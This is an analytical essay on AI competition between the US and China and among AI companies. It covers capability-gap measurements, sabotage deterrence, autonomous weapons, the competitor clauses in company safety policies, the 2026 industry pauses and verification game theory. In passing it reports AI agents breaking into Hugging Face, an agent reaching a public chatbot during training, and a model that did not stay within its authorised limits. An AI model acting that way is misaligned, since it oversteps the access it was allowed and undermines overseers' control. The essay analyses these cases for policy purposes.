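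AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and longer simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seemed to be catching up.

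But AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open-weight models would match the leap that two American models had made in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. The testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, being able to run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber at six to seven months. That is near the top of AISI's range, though the two organisations use different tests.

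DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, suggest it was only about two months behind, but CAISI put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 on a public mathematics test, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on a private software test, which no company could have trained on. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, likewise concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which exaggerates the gap.

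CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Its parent agency, NIST, says that Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and that CAISI's work is meant to advance American leadership. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard that a company lacks when it picks which of its own results to publish.

The Stanford figure makes China look closest. Stanford HAI says the gap has "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) explains that this is a difference in scores on Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference means little by itself. If the leader had 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56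 per cent of the time. Both models answer many of the users' questions well, so the votes may hide a large difference on hard problems.

Stanford also says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Anyone who prefers Stanford's measure as evidence of how close China is should also accept that, by the same measure, Chinese models have already led without gaining a lasting advantage.

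Even a lag measured in months depends partly on convention. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Analysts who accept the same scores could therefore put Kimi either eight or five months behind.

Computing power is a better guide to what China could do next. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered only a small part of China's machines. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Kimi used about an eleventh as much computing power, and it scored nearly as well less than six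 months later.

This suggests that following closely takes fairly few resources, but not that overtaking does, since a country in front has nobody to copy. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips can run more of them, so a country short of chips may fall further behind at the moment when, according to the dominance doctrine, the gap matters most.

The formula for how long a lead lasts assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace without American models to learn from. If half their progress comes from following American discoveries, an American halt would slow them to half speed, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin doubts that they depend so much on American work, since researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. Nobody has measured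 this dependence well, though it affects the length of a safe pause as much as the size of the lead does.

### Spending a lead on safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes using competition to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. In his plan, Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a lead can be used for safety, since a leader that knows every team's capability takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

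A larger lead leaves more time for safety work. If America wants to remain two months ahead, an eight-month lead allows six months of extra work and a four-month lead allows two. Measures of China's lag differ by about four months. A government that believed its lead was eight months when it was really four would do six months of extra work and end up two months behind. Aschenbrenner's strategy can therefore fail even if the government correctly judges what China wants.

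It also depends on several predictions about China. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that America could build superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. America would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. These are predictions about how a frightened nuclear power would behave in circumstances nobody has faced.

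The strategy also depends on a prediction that Washington would choose to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has sought AI dominance while showing little concern for alignment. That judgment is slightly harsh, since the administration arranged voluntary access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but those checks are mostly about misuse. A president who had won the race by rejecting every delay might well refuse a final delay for safety.

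Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing would make nuclear war more likely, leave less time for safety research, and bring less benefit than its supporters expect, since the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. For example, spies could make its advantage short-lived. They think that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of what racing promises at much lower risk. Both also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent support.

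Their point about spies especially weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because a government can't use its lead if a rival has stolen it. But their alternative also depends on predicting a rival, since it requires Beijing to cooperate or to respond to deterrence as expected. A failed attempt at cooperation may do less harm than a failed race, though.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Six weeks after his newspaper advertisement about the AI War, Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The three were still worried about China, but they opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argued that rivals would sabotage any such project, and that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from trying.

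Hendrycks and colleagues called the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead would first use spies and covert sabotage to spoil its training runs. It might then launch open cyberattacks on data centres' power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each state knows the others can do this, none would bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat largely existed already. They wanted to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and models from terrorists and building more chips at home.

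Katzke and Futerman count the same kind of attack among the dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear of it to prevent a race. Hendrycks and colleagues had a serious reason to look for an alternative to racing. They warned, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the only other choice seemed to be falling behind.

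A clear advantage of sabotage over trust is that it can work even if the rival isn't well-meaning. But the rival must believe that the other side would notice its project, be willing to attack it and succeed. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and would lose 50 if a rival wrecked its project. It should go ahead only if the chance of sabotage is below two-thirds. If it thinks that detection, willingness and success each have a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of sabotage is 73 per cent and it is deterred. If it puts each at 85 per cent, the chance of sabotage is 61 per cent and it goes ahead. With these numbers, deterrence is fragile, and one of the three estimates, willingness, is a judgement about a rival's intentions.

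Rendall and colleagues doubt all three. AI is hard to count, so a state may not notice in time. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Cyberattacks may not stop the project. Rendall and colleagues cite a sceptical commentary on the scheme by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. The scheme's name invites a misleading comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under this scheme, a government must strike first, in peacetime, on uncertain evidence about a rival's AI project.

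Even if these doubts are justified, leaders might still act. Rendall and colleagues think they might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the Cuban missiles, if they could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. But a threat that becomes credible only in the last weeks can't discourage the years of work before then, and it leaves the least time to avoid a mistake.

### Weapons that decide faster

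A rival's capabilities constrain a government most directly in war. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. An army that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't.

Some weapons already fit this argument. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both have fitted some drones with software that steers them over the last stretch of the flight. Neither side had to guess what the other intended, because its own drones were already failing to reach their targets.

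Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that falling behind was a smaller danger than rushing unsafe systems into service. A fast weapon that makes mistakes may kill its own side's soldiers. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. A state that copies its enemy's rushed weapons may therefore put itself at a disadvantage, so it has a selfish reason to test its own first.

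Scharre's point doesn't refute Work's, because a weapon with faults may still be worth using. Suppose automatic mode cuts a ship's chance of being hit in an attack from 30 per cent to 10, but each day it is on, it has a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If both losses are equally bad, the captain should switch it on whenever the chance of an attack that day is above 5 per cent. On most days the chance is lower, so the mode should stay off. The navy needs to have the automatic mode before a war, but it doesn't need to predict years ahead whether the enemy will attack.

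Larger systems are harder to switch on at the last minute, and their faults can combine. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compared autonomous weapons to automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges have since improved their rules for halting trading in a panic, but nobody can pause a war between two automated forces while their owners find out what went wrong.

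This would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use them, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch its missiles if a first strike killed its leaders. Automation might appeal to a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground, which could accept a high risk of error because it thinks the alternative is defeat. Scharre's selfish reason for caution would then no longer restrain that state. Its rival would still gain little by automating in return, since missiles that can survive a first strike, such as those on submarines, deter an attack without a fast decision.

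The race to build the best general model is only loosely connected to military competition. According to Graylin, the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive networks, and planners of American operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. Either delay is longer than a lead of four to eight months. Graylin concludes that an army gains more by certifying and integrating systems quickly than by having the newest model. He may be right, but competition would then pressure armies to rush their tests, which is what worries Scharre.

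### What a measured gap can settle

The size of the gap is enough to reject some proposals. If American companies stopped for two years while Chinese ones kept their pace, China would take the lead on every measure. A three-month halt would leave America about four months ahead if its lead is now seven months, and one month ahead if it is four. Graylin estimates a lead of only two to three months, which a three-month halt would eliminate, but he doesn't explain how he measured it. These calculations don't depend on what Beijing says, so the charge of fragility applies only partly to the argument from capability.

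The argument that competition is a constraint whatever the rival intends still depends partly on predictions of intent, because being overtaken matters only if the new leader would do harm or the old one would lose something it needs. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons were less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. Americans would dislike being overtaken by Britain in AI, but few would accept a greater risk of catastrophe to prevent it.

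How sure a government must be that China would abuse a lead in AI depends on the policy. Suppose such abuse would do a harm of 100. Staying near the frontier has drawbacks equal to 1 on the same scale and lowers the chance of a dangerous Chinese lead by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if China is more than 2.5 per cent likely to abuse that lead. An official who lowers this estimate from 30 per cent to 20 should still support it. Now suppose that refusing a three-month halt for safety tests lowers the chance of such a lead by only two points and adds 0.5 to the expected harm from accidents. Refusing is then right only if abuse is more than 25 per cent likely, so the same official should now accept the halt. This second decision depends on what China's leaders would do with a lead, which nobody can find out by testing their models or counting their chips.

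## What happens when AI companies tie their safety rules to their competitors?

AI companies also have to guess what their rivals will do, and several have written those guesses into their safety rules. Companies can observe one another more easily than rival governments can, because they sell their products publicly and their employees change jobs. But a company may train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before any competitor sees it.

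### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's original safety promise did not depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready in time.

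Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now keeps two lists. One contains measures that it plans to take whatever others do. The other contains stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix describes how far Anthropic will go beyond its own list in certain circumstances. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July update, the appendix contains three commitments:

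- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
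- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean, roughly, models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive price, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

The appendix requires no delay when a competitor is close behind and either careless or secretive, which is the situation the rivalry framing describes. The evidence required is also hard to get. Suppose "strong evidence" means being 90 per cent sure that four competitors are all careful. If Anthropic judges each one independently, it must be more than 97 per cent sure of each, so a single secretive company is enough to release it from its promise to delay.

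In April 2025 OpenAI had adopted a clause that works the other way round. If a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

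The difference between the two policies matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. OpenAI must keep its requirements until it sees a rival release something dangerous, whereas Anthropic doesn't have to meet the stricter standard until it has evidence that its rivals are careful. OpenAI's clause also involves less guessing about intentions, because it applies only after a rival's release.

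It is unclear whether OpenAI's clause will survive. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework. The next month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on rules that would require a documented safety argument before a certain kind of frontier training run could continue. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework by early December.

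Google DeepMind also wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could give a model a lower rating if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

### The reasons and the objections

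When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, and rivals' conduct wasn't the most prominent of them. First, the company had found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

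A company with no competitors would still have trouble measuring danger and keeping out foreign spies. But Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up a firm promise partly because of a prediction.

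The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. Anthropic's defenders answer that the company had always warned, in earlier versions of the policy, that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a company can make a promise explicitly conditional from the start, and many readers had understood this one as unconditional.

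OpenAI's clause also drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). The usual defence of such a clause is that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from another, but it is a poor argument about loss of control. If each company's training has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing an AI that escapes, a second company raises the chance of at least one escape from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

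### Did the companies that slowed down suffer for it?

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, which allows a rough test of the prediction that a company will lose if it slows down alone. OpenAI did so first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. For two weeks it also paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

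In September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during training, and the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI described both decisions as "pacing" in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, and said that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

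On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. More than 100 further technical employees are moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making models more capable.

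This delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the earlier pauses, because the company chose it without an emergency. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that "we undertook it proactively". The competitor clauses probably didn't require it. Constantin reports that Anthropic had said some weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is how the July policy defines a highly capable model. But Google DeepMind had just credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was near. Anthropic seems to have relied instead on its freedom to pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic (2026) had made explicit in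 April after readers asked for clarity.

Google didn't visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposal. Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, the newsletter writer Alberto thought it would be hard for anyone to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). So the companies that paused may have lost some ground to Google. But Google must have begun work on these models before most of the pauses, and one index that Google chose to mention doesn't show who is ahead overall.

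Investors didn't obviously react badly to Anthropic's delay. Its shares, which had been on the Nasdaq for less than two weeks, were trading 8.37 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. AI shares were moving a lot at the time, and nobody can tell from one day's price what investors thought of the decision. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, but outsiders can't easily check this. They can't yet judge the effect of the pauses from revenue either, because customers are still paying for models that the companies trained before they slowed down. If the pauses hurt the companies, the harm should show up in 2027, when the delayed models would otherwise have been on sale.

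Semafor argues that "safety is the product" and that slowing down was in OpenAI's commercial interest anyway, because a company with unreliable products won't last long. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that attacks somebody else's computers. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and a company that spent heavily on such protection might still lose out to competitors.

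The year is weak evidence against the prediction for other reasons too. Most of the pauses lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, when going ahead as normal would also have harmed the companies. And the companies that paused were near the front. Suppose two companies are three months apart. The leader can stop for six weeks and still be six weeks ahead, but if the follower stops for that long, it falls four and a half months behind and may lose customers it can't win back.

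Neither company slowed down entirely alone, since their summer pauses seem to have overlapped and OpenAI was still holding models back when Anthropic announced its delay. A harder test would be for a company in third or fourth place to stop for six months while everyone else continued. No company has tried this, perhaps because they all think they know what would happen.

OpenAI's new monitoring may be more informative in the long run. Constantin reported in August that it adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company can recover from a two-week pause, but for as long as it runs this kind of monitoring, it has less computing power than rivals that don't.

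### How the industry answered Amodei

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name, which employees of AI companies had published in July.

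His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the other two required cooperation from other companies and governments.

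Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. This was the easiest part of the plan to match, because evaluators slow a company down only if somebody acts on their findings. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's ("Dario is right") endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and his company released its four Gemini models over the next two months.

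Musk later qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but it would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, because a company could still use its unreleased best model to build the next one. Competitors would also find it harder to tell how far ahead the company was.

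Mark Zuckerberg disagreed more openly. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His example supports Amodei's view that companies can hold back voluntarily, though he used it to argue that they don't need to coordinate.

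Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, so a company that is behind has a reason to refuse even if it takes the danger seriously. Everyone else also has a reason to ask whether somebody other than Amodei should set the pace, which was Karpf's main point.

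The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further and says the plan would strangle new companies with rules that only rich ones can afford. Small companies would find it harder to pay for evaluators and audits. But Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, which few new companies can afford to train. The objection is more serious for a fast-growing company about to reach the frontier.

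### What a pledge can and can't replace

If two companies in an assurance game both publicly pledged to hold back, each would still have to predict whether the other would keep its pledge. Anthropic, for example, kept its unconditional pledge for about two and a half years, then withdrew it before the hardest safeguards were due.

Anthropic's own rules allow such a withdrawal but require the company to disclose it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company set up. Anthropic must then publish the new version, with a record of what it changed, no later than the day it takes effect, so competitors may get no advance notice.

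A pledge is more credible if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. The newsletter The Rundown AI argues that a workable agreement would need conditions for stopping and restarting, a definition of the activities it covers, standards of evidence and somebody with authority to decide. Anthropic's new waiting period meets some of these requirements. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Employees would know if managers broke this rule, and they could resign or talk to the press.

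Amodei thinks employees also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel to his essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". It gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, though he is describing his own company's success and offers no figures. It also works only while talented people prefer careful employers.

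The length of Anthropic's waiting period suggests how much competition still limits the company. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic waits on its own. Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment that it may extend, so caution about a new rule may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably there because Anthropic thinks it can't wait longer unless its competitors do too.

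The companies could try to agree among themselves to wait longer, but competition law limits such agreements. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google not to train larger models for a year would face much the same objection. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

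Companies have more freedom when they act separately. Each may decide to slow down, announce its reasons and respond to what the others do. Anthropic's competitor clauses are a separate action of this kind, because they commit only Anthropic and require no one else's consent. If every company published a similar clause, they might all hold back without an agreement, although a court could infer one from private assurances between executives. Companies may usually work together on technical safety standards, and they may jointly ask Congress for a law.

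Amodei and Altman have both moved in that direction, in different levels of detail. Amodei's November proposal would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would have public agencies or licensed outsiders test it. The authorities could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants this to be compulsory because one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Some people think the proposal is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

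Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, one purpose is to make sure developers don't suffer for being careful. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they cited their own September pause as a choice they had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The pause came two months after the Hugging Face incident, in an industry whose leaders talk constantly, so even well-informed companies can't see whether their rivals apply comparable standards, which is what they most need to know.

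OpenAI left open who would enforce its standards. It suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. A company could therefore miss a threshold, or appear to, because of how it measured perplexity.

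A law enforced by a regulator would deal with much of this, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei proposes combining American regulation with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and Chinese access to foreign data centres, so that American companies keep a large enough lead to be careful. American companies would then not need to predict one another, but the plan would still depend on how well the controls worked and how China responded.

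## How can AI policy depend less on predictions about rivals?

Any policy towards a rival depends on some prediction, but a government can often replace a prediction about what Xi Jinping wants with one that is easier to check, such as whether inspectors would notice that 10,000 chips had gone missing. Four kinds of remedy do this, each with different drawbacks.

| Remedy | Prediction it removes | Prediction it leaves | Main cost |
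|---|---|---|---|
| Measures worth taking whatever the rival does | What the rival wants | Whether the measure works | Money and some delay |
| A commitment that lapses on a trigger | Whether the rival will hold back for good | Whether its racing will show in time | False alarms |
| Verification | Whether the rival will keep its word | Whether it has hidden chips | Exposed secrets and years of engineering |
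| Direct communication | What a sudden incident means | Whether the rival is telling the truth | Little money, but some false comfort |

### Measures that pay off either way

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Better security protects the weights from terrorists as well as Chinese spies, so an official who changes his mind about China may want to spend more or less on security, but he has no reason to stop. Nixon's advisers reasoned the same way about giving up biological weapons.

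*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists securing model weights among the work that must start early. Scher and Thiergart add that with strong chip controls and very secure weights, the United States might not need an international agreement for a while, because it could control frontier AI through domestic law. But that approach still depends on predicting how soon China will make enough good chips of its own.

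Safety research and incident reporting mostly pass the same test. A law requiring companies to report every AI system that escaped its limits would help officials judge how dangerous the technology is. Safety research is a less clear case, because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, so companies may release the model sooner. Publishing the method also helps rivals.

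Measures that people can support whatever they believe about rivals' intentions tend to require little sacrifice. If better security delays American companies by a month, hardly anyone will object, but if it delays them by six, an official who fears China may well object. The measures with broad support are worth having, but policymakers would still have to decide whether to hold back on AI development.

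### Commitments that lapse

A government that fears being left behind can promise to hold back until its rival does something observable. Britain, France and the United States did this in their naval treaty of March 1936, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the talks, so the negotiators added escape clauses. The gun limit rose to 16 inches because Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. In early 1938 Japan refused to tell the three governments whether it was building ships above the tonnage limit, and that June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

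The three governments didn't need to know Japan's plans, because Japan's refusal to answer was enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest the same presumption for AI and note that it has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation. But the governments couldn't tell from the refusal that Japan had gone as far as building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

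For AI, the trigger could be a training run above an agreed size or a refusal to admit inspectors. The earlier assurance game (4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone) shows how much this helps. Suppose the government holds back at first, detects a racing rival in time with probability d, and then races too. Its average payoff against a racing rival is then d instead of 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q + d(1 − q) to the government and racing from the start is still worth 2q + 1, so holding back is better when q exceeds (1 − d)/(2 − d).

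If a government has no chance of catching its rival cheating, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to one third if the chance of detection, d, is 0.5, and to one sixth if d is 0.8. A government that thinks its rival is only 20 per cent likely to hold back should therefore race if it could never detect cheating, but hold back if it would detect cheating 80 per cent of the time. Better detection doesn't remove the need to predict what the rival will do, but it lets a government hold back with much less confidence that the rival will too.

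This doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because detecting that a rival is racing protects a government from being left behind but doesn't reduce its own incentive to get ahead. If racing alone is worth 5, racing from the start is worth 4q + 1, and holding back can't be worth more than that, however good the detection is.

The rival must also be able to catch the government racing. Suppose each side detects the other's racing with probability d and responds by racing. Cheating on a rival that would otherwise hold back then gives the government 5 − 4d, which is less than the 4 it would get by also holding back once d is above one quarter. At that point, the game becomes an assurance game. If d is 0.8, the government should hold back whenever q is above one twelfth. A government in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has a selfish reason to let its rival inspect it.

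A country has to find a rival's secret project early enough to respond. Suppose the project needs 12 months to gain a lasting lead, and the country has an 18 per cent chance of finding it each month. If the country needs four months to get its own programme back up to speed, it has eight months to find the project and will do so about 80 per cent of the time. If it needs eight months, it has only four months to find the project, and its chance falls to 55 per cent. It would then have to be 31 per cent sure of its rival before holding back, rather than 17 per cent.

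A country can shorten that delay by keeping chips, power and staff in reserve, but rivals may see the reserve as preparation to break the agreement, which is another case of the security dilemma. For example, China has complained for years about Japan's stockpile of more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, which Japan says is for reactor fuel. Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking that the reserve chips stay switched off, although rivals would still know that the country could switch them on.

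Triggers can also misfire, as American officials found in 1979 when they mistook a long-standing Soviet brigade in Cuba for a new one. Ending a commitment is public, so suppose that a false alarm makes both sides race and leaves the government with a payoff of 1 instead of 4. With 80 per cent detection, a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the threshold from 17 to 22 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance raises it to 33. Even a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter adds up to a one in three chance of at least one over five years. With that five-year risk, the government should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too.

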